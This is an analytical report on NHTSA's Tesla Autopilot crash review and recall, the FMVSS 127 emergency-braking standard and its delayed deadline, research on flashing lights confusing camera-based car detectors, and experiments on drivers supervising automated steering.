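For eleven of the sixteen crashes, NHTSA had detailed data on the driver. All eleven had their hands on the wheel, according to the cars, and none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine had received no alert to pay attention until the last minute, and four had received none at all since they last switched Autopilot on. (NHTSA also writes that only two drivers got alerts in the last five minutes. That is hard to square with the other counts, though on either version the monitor had been satisfied with most of these drivers until very late.)

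NHTSA also looked closely at 191 crashes of all kinds. It removed 85 because of outside factors, such as another vehicle's actions, or because there was too little information. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor seemed to be that the driver intervened ineffectively or not at all. In about a quarter, it seemed to be the use of Autopilot in conditions that the owner's manual warned about, such as rain, ice or roads other than limited-access highways. Logs existed for 43 of the 106 crashes, and in 37 of those the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before the crash.

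A sceptical reader might give little weight to the 37 crashes in which the driver's hands were on the wheel, because a driver startled by a collision warning may well grab it.

 The alert histories from the emergency scenes are better evidence, since they cover minutes of driving.

### Sorting 956 crashes

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains how the full review worked. For 446 crashes between January 2018 and August 2022, staff studied onboard video, event data recorders and the cars' logs. Another 510 crashes, from the following year, came from reports that manufacturers must file on certain crashes under the Standing General Order (SGO). For these, staff relied mainly on Tesla's narratives and had video or logs for only some. When they had neither, they assigned a confidence level based on the material Tesla said it held.

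| Category | 2018 to August 2022 | August 2022 to August 2023 | Total | Fatal crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of grip, usually on a wet road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver cancelled the steering by accident | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| Set aside: other vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
| Set aside: too little information | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
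| Set aside: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Set aside: Full Self-Driving Beta | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Set aside: other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA analysed 467 crashes and set aside 489. It set aside 131 of the 489 because they had too little information, so in those cases at least, being set aside did not clear Autopilot. Of the 29 fatal crashes, 16 were among those set aside.

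Road departures made up 256 of the 467 crashes. In the low-grip cases, the car lost traction and left its lane almost at once. In the others, the driver turned the wheel hard enough to switch off Autosteer, Tesla's lane-centring feature, while the cruise control kept running. The car then held its speed with nobody steering it, and in 43 of the first 55 such cases it crashed within five seconds. These crashes have little to do with stopped vehicles, but NHTSA grouped them with the frontal-plane crashes because it saw signs in all three types that drivers had disengaged from driving.

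All 13 fatal crashes among the 467 were frontal-plane crashes, and they killed 14 people. NHTSA attributes 49 injuries to the 211 frontal-plane crashes, but its table includes injuries only from the first batch, so the true number is probably higher.

Frontal-plane crashes made up 57% of the analysed crashes in the first batch and 31% in the second. Drivers are unlikely to have changed that much in a year. More likely, the crashes in the second batch reached NHTSA by a different route, in which case neither percentage is a good guide to how common each type of crash is.

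The frontal-plane category also includes crashes in which the car did not hit a stationary vehicle. Both examples that NHTSA singles out are of this kind: a Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a highway in Warrenton, Virginia, and another hit a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina. NHTSA does not say how many of the 211 crashes were collisions with stationary vehicles.

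### How long the hazard was in view

For 109 of the 143 frontal-plane crashes in the first batch, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. The last column below is a rough calculation for a car at 70 mph, allowing 1.5 seconds for the driver to react and 1.8 seconds for full braking, or 3.3 seconds in total.

| Hazard visible for | Crashes | Share | At 70 mph, an attentive driver could |
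| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% | Stop with plenty of room |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% | Stop |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% | Stop in some cases, slow down in others |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% | Barely slow down, or perhaps swerve |

So an attentive driver could have avoided more than half of these crashes, and probably many of the 42 in the third row. This strongly supports calling the crashes avoidable as a group, but it is weaker support for the statement in NHTSA's closing summary that drivers in all 211 had time to "avoid or mitigate" the collision. NHTSA had no such measurement for 102 of them, including the whole second batch, and "mitigate" includes slowing the car by a few miles per hour before impact.

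NHTSA could also reconstruct what the driver did in 135 crashes. Drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82% of these crashes, and steered less than a second before impact or not at all in 78%.

These percentages describe only drivers who crashed. A driver who looked up five seconds before reaching the fire truck and braked in time isn't in the data, so a set of crashes like this one will include many drivers who reacted late, whatever the car. Drivers without any automation also hit stopped vehicles after looking away. The review shows that inattention was present in most of these crashes, but it can't show how often Autopilot users stop watching the road, or whether they would have watched more carefully without it.

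### Tesla against its competitors

NHTSA decided against comparing carmakers by their counts of crash reports because the companies collect crash data differently. Tesla receives data from its cars automatically, while most of the other makers that NHTSA asked rely on customers to file claims. Tesla's data also have gaps. According to NHTSA, the company mostly learns of crashes in which airbags or similar devices fired, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record.

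NHTSA compared Tesla's design with those of twelve other manufacturers by sending them questions and trying their systems on the road. It concluded that Tesla was "an industry outlier" because the company combined weak checks on the driver with a system that would operate almost anywhere.

Autopilot's clearest difference from the other systems NHTSA tested was in the steering. A driver who tried to adjust Autopilot's course felt resistance, and pushing through it switched Autosteer off. The other systems let the driver steer and then resumed lane centring on their own. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage people from taking part in driving, which seems right, because drivers will learn not to make small corrections if each one turns the feature off. The design may also have contributed to the crashes in which drivers switched Autosteer off without noticing.

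NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas other makers used words such as "assist", "sense" or "team". This part of the comparison has the least support, since NHTSA cites no measurements of what drivers believed, and the plaintiffs' expert at the Key Largo trial had none either.

NHTSA did not publish the competitors' results, so outsiders cannot check how far Tesla was from the rest. The comparison also does not prove that better monitoring would have prevented the crashes. Ford's system had a driver-facing camera and steering that tolerated small corrections, yet the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes still happened. Two crashes cannot show how many others the camera prevented, but matching the competition was evidently not enough to prevent every crash.

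### Why NHTSA put the defect in the driver controls

NHTSA wrote in 2022 that misuse by the driver "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly if the design or operation of the system makes the misuse foreseeable. Tesla's manual told drivers to watch the road, but under this reasoning that instruction would not by itself rule out a defect. A Level 2 system depends on a human supervisor, so the maker has to design it to help a human supervise.

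In its closing summary, NHTSA found that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it, because it was easy to engage and exerted strong control over the car, while its checks on the driver were weak. This mismatch left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. On this view, the defect is that Tesla let drivers stop watching the road, which causes harm when the car fails to detect an obstacle such as a fire truck.

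There is a good argument for NHTSA's focus on the driver controls rather than on missed detections. A Level 2 system need not detect every hazard, so NHTSA could call a particular miss a defect only if it had a standard for how often such a system must detect a stopped vehicle, and no such standard existed. It didn't need one to fault the driver controls, because it could point out that drivers met all of Tesla's criteria for attention and then failed to react to something in plain view. It also found crashes with late or no evasive action across all versions of Tesla's hardware, which used several different sets of sensors.

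The definition of Level 2 makes the driver responsible for watching the road, but it does not set a standard for how well the system must detect obstacles. If a miss could never be a defect because the driver was supposed to be watching, then even the worst detection would not count as one. The definition also does not apply to automatic emergency braking (AEB), which is separate from Level 2 and did not intervene in about half of the sixteen emergency-scene crashes. Strengthening the driver controls does not resolve whether AEB's performance was reasonable for cars of that age, which is a question about its design.

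Most of these crashes would have been avoided if either the car had recognised the fire truck five seconds away and slowed down or the driver had been watching. Crash reports cannot establish which failure was the single cause. Choosing one is partly a judgement about what a manufacturer could reasonably have fixed, and NHTSA's focus on driver monitoring is sensible on those grounds. More sensitive detection causes more false braking (the subject of NHTSA's separate investigation PE22002), whereas stricter monitoring mostly annoys drivers.

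### Data that NHTSA requested but did not publish

NHTSA collected evidence about detection. In October 2021, it asked Tesla about software updates meant to help the cars detect emergency lights in low light. In August 2022, it sent Tesla a list of incidents and asked, for each one, which neural network the car was running, when forward collision warning sounded, when automatic emergency braking engaged and how much it slowed the car (NHTSA, 2022). It also asked the other manufacturers how their systems detect emergency scenes.

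Almost none of this appears in the two documents that closed the case. NHTSA does not sort the 211 crashes by sensor type, by the object struck, or by whether a vehicle ahead had just changed lanes and revealed it. The findings do not show whether cars with cameras alone did worse than cars with radar, or whether the emergency-light update helped. NHTSA reports that the crashes occurred on every hardware version, but this does not mean they were equally common on each.

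For nearly all of these crashes, the review therefore does not show whether a learned detector failed to recognise the vehicle or a written rule stopped the car from responding. NHTSA may have had good reasons for withholding these details, since manufacturers can claim confidentiality for such data. As a result, the largest review of these crashes offers very little to anyone trying to build a car that brakes for a fire truck.

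### What the recall changed

NHTSA began presenting its concerns to Tesla on October 16, 2023, and on December 12 the company filed recall 23V838. The recall covered essentially every Tesla in the United States with Autopilot, and Tesla delivered the remedy as a software update. In its filing, Tesla wrote that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

NHTSA has since described its findings as aligned with Tesla's conclusion. However, Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla disagreed with the agency's findings in the defect notice, though it accepted the recall and the extra warnings. Tesla also defended Autopilot's record in a post, quoted by TheBlaze, that gave a rate of one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in the last quarter of 2022. NHTSA notes that Tesla's published rates typically count only crashes in which airbags or similar devices deployed.

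NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) breaks the remedy into five items. The table's last column describes how much each could help a driver approaching a stopped vehicle on a highway.

| Problem | Change | Relevance to a stopped vehicle on a highway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers lose track of which functions are on | Optional setting: one pull of the stalk starts Autopilot, and an accidental steering override then cancels the cruise control too | Little, as it is aimed at road departures |
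| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks when approaching traffic controls off the highway | None, though it might have mattered at Key Largo |
| Drivers disengage as soon as Autopilot is on | More monitoring just after activation | Only in the first moments of use |
| Drivers disengage later | One-week suspension after three or five "strikeouts", depending on whether a cabin camera is available | Only for drivers who set off many warnings |
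| Alerts are small and low on the screen | Larger text, higher up, in the Model 3 and Model Y | Only if the car issues an alert |

The suspension is the strongest of these measures. George McGee's 23 strikeouts before the Key Largo crash would have led to between four and seven suspensions if he had not changed his behavior in response to them.

But McGee was not typical of the drivers whose crashes started the investigation, most of whom had their hands on the wheel and had seen few alerts or none. Larger alerts and strikes have no effect on a driver who satisfies the monitor, because that driver receives neither. To reach these drivers, Tesla would have had to change what counts as paying attention, most obviously by using the cabin camera to check where the driver is looking. None of the five items, as NHTSA describes them, plainly does that on an ordinary stretch of highway.

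### Whether the update worked

On April 25, 2024, the day it closed the original investigation, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, to examine whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons: crashes in updated cars, the agency's preliminary tests, a part of the remedy that owners had to switch on themselves, and other updates that Tesla had left out of the recall.

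NHTSA found 20 crashes in cars with the recall update installed. Nine were frontal-plane crashes, six involved a loss of grip, and five followed an accidental steering override. NHTSA recorded no injuries in any of them.

Twenty crashes in updated cars show that the problem persisted, but not whether it became less common. In the last year of the original review, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of these three types, or 18 a month. The 20 crashes occurred within about four and a half months of the recall, or fewer than five a month. These figures don't establish a three-quarters drop, because the later count was preliminary and excluded cars without the update, and many cars received the update partway through the period. A fair test would compare crashes per mile on Autopilot with and without the new software, and NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage needed to make that comparison.

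At its research centre in Ohio, NHTSA compared cars before and after the update, obscuring the cabin camera in the updated cars, and found no difference in when the warnings began. The update apparently did not make the first warning come any earlier for a driver whose camera is blocked. It may have done more in cars with a working camera, which the test did not cover. The test also measured only when the warnings began and did not examine the suspensions.

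NHTSA had other complaints about how Tesla carried out the remedy. On cars already on the road, the single-pull setting was off by default, and drivers could turn it on and off in a menu, even while driving. After releasing the update, Tesla changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that follows activation. NHTSA wanted to know why, because a software remedy can easily be changed after release. Tesla had also issued updates outside the recall to reduce hydroplaning crashes and high-speed crashes in turn lanes. NHTSA had raised both types of crash with the company before the recall. If these updates addressed a safety defect, they arguably belonged in the recall, where the agency could hold Tesla to them.

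In the letter, NHTSA asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each part of the remedy would prevent, and whether it had tested the designs on human participants. Tesla had until July 1, 2024, to reply or face fines of up to $27,168 a day, according to IoT World Today.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars as having had the update by the end of 2025, or 98.8% of those recalled. This figure shows only that the cars received the software, not that the update fixed the problem. In a recall for a mechanical fault, a rate that high would nearly amount to success, because replacing the part usually repairs the car.

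RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a public list, still showed RQ24009 as open in April 2026, two years after it began and well past NHTSA's eight-month target. Without a finding, the best available evidence is the preliminary test and a few crashes from early 2024. This evidence gives reason to doubt the remedy but is too limited for a firm conclusion.

### Ford, Full Self-Driving and Comma

NHTSA has looked beyond driver engagement in its later cases. It began investigating Ford's BlueCruise in April 2024, after the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes with stopped cars. When it moved to an engineering analysis in January 2025, it described Ford's high-speed rule for stationary vehicles. The rule is a specific reason why the car may not brake, and the Autopilot findings include no such reason. NHTSA usually aims to finish an engineering analysis within 18 months, which in this case meant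 by July 2026.

If NHTSA decided that the driver monitor was the problem, Ford might have to change the rule for resetting its timer. If NHTSA blamed the speed rule instead, the natural remedy would be to lower the top speed for hands-free driving or to make the cruise control respond to stopped vehicles on the highway. Either change could reduce the harm to a driver who still looked away.

A newer Tesla case falls somewhere between the two approaches. In March, NHTSA (2026) opened an engineering analysis of Full Self-Driving to determine whether the software can detect when poor visibility has degraded its performance and alert the driver in time to respond. This treats the car's perception as a possible defect without requiring the car to detect everything, which fits the definition of Level 2 fairly well. It would help less with a fire truck on a clear night. Software can measure fog or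 darkness, but if it misses a vehicle in good conditions, it detects no problem that would trigger a warning.

NHTSA's 2026 investigation of Comma concerns an aftermarket device that adds automated steering and speed control to cars from other makers. A car fitted with the device combines Comma's software and driver monitoring with the original manufacturer's brakes and emergency systems. Neither company designed that combination, which can complicate assigning responsibility for a crash. If such a car hits a stopped vehicle, a finding about driver engagement would implicate Comma, while a finding about emergency braking could implicate the carmaker.

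## Track and laboratory tests of braking for stopped vehicles

When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, no standard defined how well a car must respond to a stopped vehicle. Two weeks later the agency published one for automatic emergency braking (AEB), Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127). Carmakers do not have to meet it yet, and most track evidence still comes from rating programmes, which test cars well below highway speed.

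### The standard test

In the basic test, a car drives straight at the back of a dummy car, and the testers record whether it warns the driver or brakes. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the US rule published online in the eCFR, requires the dummy to be in the middle of the lane, facing the same way as the approaching car. The test driver holds a steady speed from five seconds before the expected impact. Once the forward collision warning (FCW) sounds, the driver releases the accelerator within half a second, unless cruise control is running. The car passes if it stops without touching the dummy.

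The tests take place in easy conditions, on a straight, dry, nearly level road in daylight, with no rain, fog or low sun ahead. No bridge or sign hangs over the road, and nothing else stands within 7.4 metres (24 feet) of the car's path. These rules make results repeatable, but they also remove the bridges, signs and guardrails that radar software can confuse with a stopped vehicle.

The table compares the top speeds, which come from the NTSB and the text of the standard. The last column is the distance a car needs to stop under full braking.

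| Test or crash | Speed towards the stopped vehicle | Distance needed to stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), AEB | 25 mph | 28 feet |
| US NCAP, FCW | 45 mph | 80 feet |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), AEB, original test | 25 mph | 28 feet |
| IIHS, AEB, protocol of April 2025 | 43 mph | 74 feet |
| Euro NCAP, AEB and FCW | 50 mph | 97 feet |
| FMVSS 127, driver does not brake | 50 mph | 97 feet |
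| FMVSS 127, driver brakes after the warning | 62 mph | 146 feet |
| Philadelphia crash | 72 mph | 194 feet |
| San Antonio crash | 75 mph | 208 feet |

The 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E performed well in the tests of all three rating programmes, according to the NTSB. Two of these cars then hit stopped vehicles at more than 70 mph without braking. The programmes never tested the car at such speeds, so the good scores don't contradict the crashes.

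A good result at 25 mph is weak evidence that a system will stop in time at 75 mph, because at the higher speed the software has to make a harder judgement from a much smaller image. At 25 mph it can wait to brake fully until the dummy car is 28 feet away, where a car six feet wide spans about 12 degrees of the camera's view. At 75 mph it has to start full braking at about 210 feet, where the same car spans 1.6 degrees.

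Euro NCAP also tests how cars respond while adaptive cruise control (ACC) is running. Its 2024 protocol includes cut-outs, in which the car ahead changes lanes and reveals another vehicle two or three seconds before a collision. But the test car travels at no more than 56 mph, and the revealed vehicle is moving, which makes it easier for radar to detect. Euro NCAP has not run these tests on any Mach-E. The NTSB did not test how well radar-camera systems detect a stationary vehicle at highway speed in the dark. It relied on the rating programmes' protocols when it judged that both crashes were probably beyond the cars' abilities.

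The US programme has rated FCW since model year 2011 and added AEB later (Federal Register, 2025). According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit AEB to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States. Because almost all new cars now have AEB, buyers learn very little from knowing that a particular car has it. They need to know how fast the car can be going and still brake in time for a stopped vehicle on a highway, and in what light.

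### What FMVSS 127 requires

The NTSB describes FMVSS 127 as requiring AEB to completely avoid hitting stationary vehicles at speeds up to 62 mph, day and night. The rule itself requires less in both respects.

If the driver does nothing, the car must avoid the dummy at speeds up to 80 km/h (50 mph). In the tests at up to 100 km/h (62 mph), the driver brakes moderately, at about 0.4 g, one second after the warning begins, and the car must add whatever braking is still needed. If the warning comes at least about 4.6 seconds before impact, the driver's braking alone would be nearly enough to stop the car from 100 km/h. If it comes later, AEB must supply more of the braking.

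The two Ford drivers did not brake, and neither did the Tesla drivers at Culver City and Key Largo. When the driver does not brake, the standard requires the car to stop in time only at speeds up to 50 mph, rather than 62, even on a test track.

The tests with a stopped vehicle also take place only in daylight. AEB must still operate in the dark, but the no-contact tests in darkness use pedestrian dummies, and the fastest of those is run at 65 km/h (40 mph). The NTSB writes that the standard would have required the Ford in Philadelphia to avoid the Elantra at 45 mph. A compliant car would have to pass that test only in daylight, so it could perform worse in a dark work zone at 3:16 a.m. without any required test showing it.

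Between 62 and 90 mph, AEB must apply the brakes when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent, but no test specifies how early it must brake or how much speed the car must lose. The dummy vehicle always faces directly away from the car, so the tests do not include a diagonally parked fire truck, as at Culver City, or an SUV standing side-on, as at Key Largo, at any speed.

Testers may run the tests with cruise control on, in any setting. Even then, the tests would not reveal Ford's rule against slowing for vehicles that have never moved, because the rule takes effect above 62 or 65 mph, roughly the tests' top speed. A car with the same rule could pass every test and still behave on the highway as the Mach-E did, apart from any braking its AEB added.

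Manufacturers may no longer give drivers a control that switches AEB off, except in a few cases such as police cars and towing. This requirement would change the design of the Mach-E, because Ford included such a control.

The standard also tests for false braking in two scenarios. The car drives at 50 mph over a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches, and between two parked dummy cars about 15 feet apart. Testers run each scenario with and without the driver braking. The car fails if AEB adds 0.25 g or more of braking beyond what the driver applies.

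Four runs can catch false braking only if the software brakes for a large share of harmless objects. Software that brakes for one harmless object in 1,000, the rate that produced two false brakings a week in the earlier example, would pass all four runs 99.6% of the time if the plate and the gap were no more confusing than other objects. The tests also leave out overhead bridges and signs, which Ford gave as reasons for caution. Owners' complaints will probably reveal more about false braking than these tests do.

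### From 74 mph to 39

Braking that begins too late to prevent a crash can still save lives. The NTSB illustrated this with a car that starts braking 146 feet from a stopped vehicle, just far enough away to stop from 62 mph. At 74 mph, the car would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph.

The calculation follows from the physics of constant braking. After a distance *d* at deceleration *a*, a car that started at speed *v* has a remaining speed of

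√(*v*² − 2*ad*).

At 74 mph, the car covers 109 feet per second, so it travels about 22 feet in the 0.2 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. That leaves 124 feet of full braking. The car hits at 42 mph if it loses no speed during the build-up, or at 38 mph if the force rises steadily, and the NTSB's figure lies between the two.

The risk of serious injury rises much faster than impact speed. The NTSB cites a study of US crash data by Doecke and colleagues (2020), which put the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. The San Antonio crash, in which the Honda driver died, happened at almost exactly 74 mph.

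The result in this example depends on where braking begins, which the standard does not specify above 62 mph. At 74 mph, a car covers 146 feet in about 1.3 seconds. It would hit the stopped vehicle at about 55 mph if AEB began braking 100 feet away, and at about 67 mph if AEB began braking 50 feet away. In Philadelphia, the software first detected the Elantra when it was less than 50 feet away. AEB that began braking there would have "activated" but hardly slowed the car. The NTSB itself calls the benefit above 62 mph speculative.

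A system that can stop from 62 mph has to recognise the vehicle from at least 146 feet away. It would be odd if the same system had to be much closer to recognise the vehicle at 74 mph, unless its maker had deliberately raised the confidence threshold at higher speeds. Carmakers have a motive to raise it, because they worry more about false braking when the car is going faster, and FMVSS 127 has no test to discourage this.

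### The deadline and the dispute over it

Most manufacturers have to comply from September 1, 2029. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving this to September 1, 2031, with small manufacturers following a year later. The 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal, which is open to public comment for 60 days after publication. The title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound already settled.

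In June 2024, several carmakers and their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider the standard. That November, NHTSA made small technical corrections, including one to a pedestrian test, and denied the other requests. The alliance's president called this "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the alliance sued in January 2025 and that a federal appeals court put the case on hold the next month. It also cites NHTSA's original estimate that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

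NHTSA bases the delay on track results. Its preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars show that current AEB systems have trouble "consistently avoiding contact in high-speed and low-light scenarios". Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". This is a change from 2023, when NHTSA proposed the standard and cited its own 2020 research as showing that tests at higher speeds were practicable.

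The new results are consistent with Ford's low expectations for radar-camera braking at highway speed at night. But NHTSA's announcement gives no failure rates, speeds or models, and does not specify whether the low-light failures involved cars or pedestrians. Pedestrians seem more likely, because the standard's tests in the dark use only pedestrian dummies. The tested cars were also built four years before the deadline, so they are weak evidence of what carmakers could build by then.

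Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected to the proposal to extend the compliance deadline for the automatic emergency braking (AEB) rule in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the group as calling it "an unnecessary delay". The group also finds it confounding that the Department of Transportation is speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars, which also use automatic braking.

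A delay that covered only stopping from high speed would be easier to defend, because that is the hard part of the standard and carmakers may well need longer for it. The ban on switching AEB off would also be delayed until 2031, although it requires no better sensors. NHTSA is asking for data on false braking and on the danger of unexpected braking, which should show whether the obstacle is detection itself or the number of false alarms that comes with it.

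### Flashing lights and image detectors

None of these tests covers the emergency scenes that started the Autopilot investigation, where most of the crashes happened after dark and near flashing lights. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) tested whether the lights could disrupt the software that detects cars in camera images. They mounted flashing lights on ordinary parked cars, filmed them, and ran the video through four widely used detectors: YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. For each frame, a detector gives a confidence score from 0 to 1 that a car is present. A driving system would ignore the car whenever the score fell below a threshold.

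In the first experiment, the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 recorded a white Honda Civic for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on. The detectors' scores held steady above 0.9 with the lights off, but three of the detectors' scores fluctuated with them on, at times falling below 0.4. In the most extreme pair of frames, SSD scored the same car 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

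The researchers found similar swings in video from six other driver-assistance cameras and a smartphone. One of the six cameras came from an unnamed second maker of Level 2 systems. The other five were off-the-shelf devices that the paper classes as Level 1, although it lists only functions that detect and warn, and none that drive the car.

Several checks suggest that the flashing lights caused the detectors' scores to fluctuate. One set of lights, measured with an optical sensor, flashed about 1.3 times a second, and the scores for a car with those lights rose and fell at the same rate. Darkness made the effect worse. In a series of videos from daylight to night, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in the brightest conditions and 0.59 in complete darkness. The scores stayed high when the lights were off or there was plenty of daylight.

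The size of the effect depends heavily on the lights. Across seven patterns of red and blue flashes, Faster R-CNN scored the car below 0.4 in about 20% of frames. With blue lights alone, it scored the car above 0.9 in about 90% of frames. So the car was detectable most of the time even with the red and blue lights.

That makes it hard to explain a whole crash by flicker. In those of NHTSA's sixteen emergency-scene crashes that had video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds. Lights flashing 1.3 times a second would go through about ten cycles in that time, and the detector could recover in each. Flicker could hide a fire truck until the last second only if the software needed a long unbroken run of confident detections, which is possible. Feldman and colleagues added three tracking programs, which link detections from one frame to the next, and none made up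 for the lost frames. But none of the three was a carmaker's tracker, and these programs do not decide when to brake.

The researchers' proposed remedy, Caracetamol, runs two detectors on every frame. The original detector works on the original image, so the system keeps everything it would have found before. A second copy, retrained on night scenes with artificial flashing lights, works on an image from which another network has removed the glare. The software then combines the two sets of detections. The table gives average confidence scores for cars in real YouTube videos of emergency vehicles.

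| Detector | Original | Retrained only | Glare removal only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

Retraining accounts for nearly all of the improvement in Faster R-CNN, while YOLOv3 needed both retraining and glare removal. Removing the glare alone did not help any of the three detectors, so a picture that looks cleaner to a person is evidently not always easier for a detector. With four existing glare-removal methods, Faster R-CNN's average score fell from 0.63 on the raw video to between 0.44 and 0.59.

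With YOLOv3, the glare-removal network and the retrained detector together processed 38 to 50 frames a second on the researchers' graphics cards. The researchers did not time the complete system, which also has to run the original detector on every frame, so its speed in a car is uncertain. The main gap in the evaluation is false detections, because all of the paper's detection measures are of how confidently the software recognises cars that are there. Combining two detectors can add their mistakes together, and a carmaker would need to know how often the combined system brakes unnecessarily.

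The experiments are good evidence that flashing lights at night can disrupt common image detectors, but much weaker evidence about the Tesla crashes. The detectors were general-purpose models trained on a public collection of photographs, and Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's own networks or to its video of the crashes. They also did not study radar, which many of the older Teslas carried and which visible light does not affect. Flashing emergency lights cannot explain the failures in Philadelphia or Key Largo, where the stopped vehicles were ordinary cars.

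NHTSA's reply to the researchers lends the idea some support. The agency told them it knew of driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present", but this does not establish that glare caused those failures.

A track test could come closer to showing whether emergency lights affect how early a car warns or brakes. Testers would drive the same car at the same stationary vehicle on a dark track, with the stationary vehicle's emergency lights on in half the runs. The stopped-vehicle test in FMVSS 127 would need little adaptation, but as written it takes place in daylight, when the lights had the least effect on the detectors.

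## Experiments on drivers who supervise automation

Carmakers do not yet have to make cars brake for a stopped vehicle at highway speed, and Ford designed its cruise control not to brake for one. At those speeds the driver is the main safeguard. Drivers can fail to brake because they are looking away, but experiments have found that some watch the obstacle approach and wait for the car to respond.

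### Watching the obstacle and not responding

For *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues ran three test-track experiments with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on driving automation. Each participant spent half an hour supervising a Volvo that steered itself and followed another car at 43 mph, almost without fault. The car ahead then swerved around an inflatable dummy car or a full rubbish bag, about three seconds before the Volvo would reach the obstacle.

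At that speed, a car travels about 190 feet in three seconds. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would need about 170 feet to stop, and could also steer around the obstacle.

The first 30 participants were briefly told to supervise the car and got no reminders. Their car braked for the dummy by itself. More than a third of them looked away from the road or closed their eyes for over eight seconds at least once. The longest lapse lasted 39.6 seconds, and one driver was asleep when the dummy appeared. Only one driver steered before the automatic braking began, but the braking began just one second after the car ahead swerved.

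For the other 76 participants, the car did not brake. They also got fuller instructions and reminders to watch the road, and half of those who had classroom training got reminders to hold the wheel as well.

| Drivers | Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Crashed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | Two-page manual | Eyes | Bag | 5 (31%) |
| 15 | Classroom training | Eyes | Bag | 4 (27%) |
| 15 | Classroom training | Eyes | Dummy car | 3 (20%) |
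| 15 | Classroom training | Eyes and hands | Bag | 4 (27%) |
| 15 | Classroom training | Eyes and hands | Dummy car | 5 (33%) |

In total, 21 of the 76 drivers crashed, or 28%. With so few people, the true rate for drivers like these could be from about 19% to 39%. The classroom training had covered almost exactly this situation, explaining that the system does not detect objects on the road and that the driver has to brake or steer.

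The experiment separates attention from expectation because the reminders largely kept drivers watching the road. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers who got reminders looked at the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% for the first group. Yet more of them crashed than looking away alone would explain. In interviews, most of the drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act, or had trusted the car. On a seven-point scale, those who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, against 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed the same 76 drivers and found that only those with high trust had crashed.

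The separation is not perfect, though. Of the 16 drivers who crashed after classroom training, six had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who did not crash. The participants also rated their trust after the event, when those who had hit the dummy car had a reason to say they had trusted the system. Holding the wheel made no measurable difference, but groups of 30 are too small to rule out a modest benefit.

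Seeing the car make a mistake did not reliably solve the problem either. For each of the 16 drivers with the manual, the Volvo drifted slowly into the next lane halfway through the drive. Six of them did not steer it back, and a quarter of an hour later five of the 16 hit the bag.

Victor and colleagues had no manual-driving group, so the 28% does not measure how much worse supervision is than driving. The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) compared the two. Drivers using the automation began to respond to hazards significantly later than manual drivers, with less time left before a collision. Most of the manual drivers had acted before the situation became urgent.

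### Rare hazards and long glances

Drivers also have expectations about the road. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed licensed drivers dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed an immediate response. Participants missed 18% of the hazards when half the clips contained one, and 40% when 4% of the clips did. In a separate experiment, where 1% of the clips contained a hazard, participants missed 57%, the figure quoted earlier.

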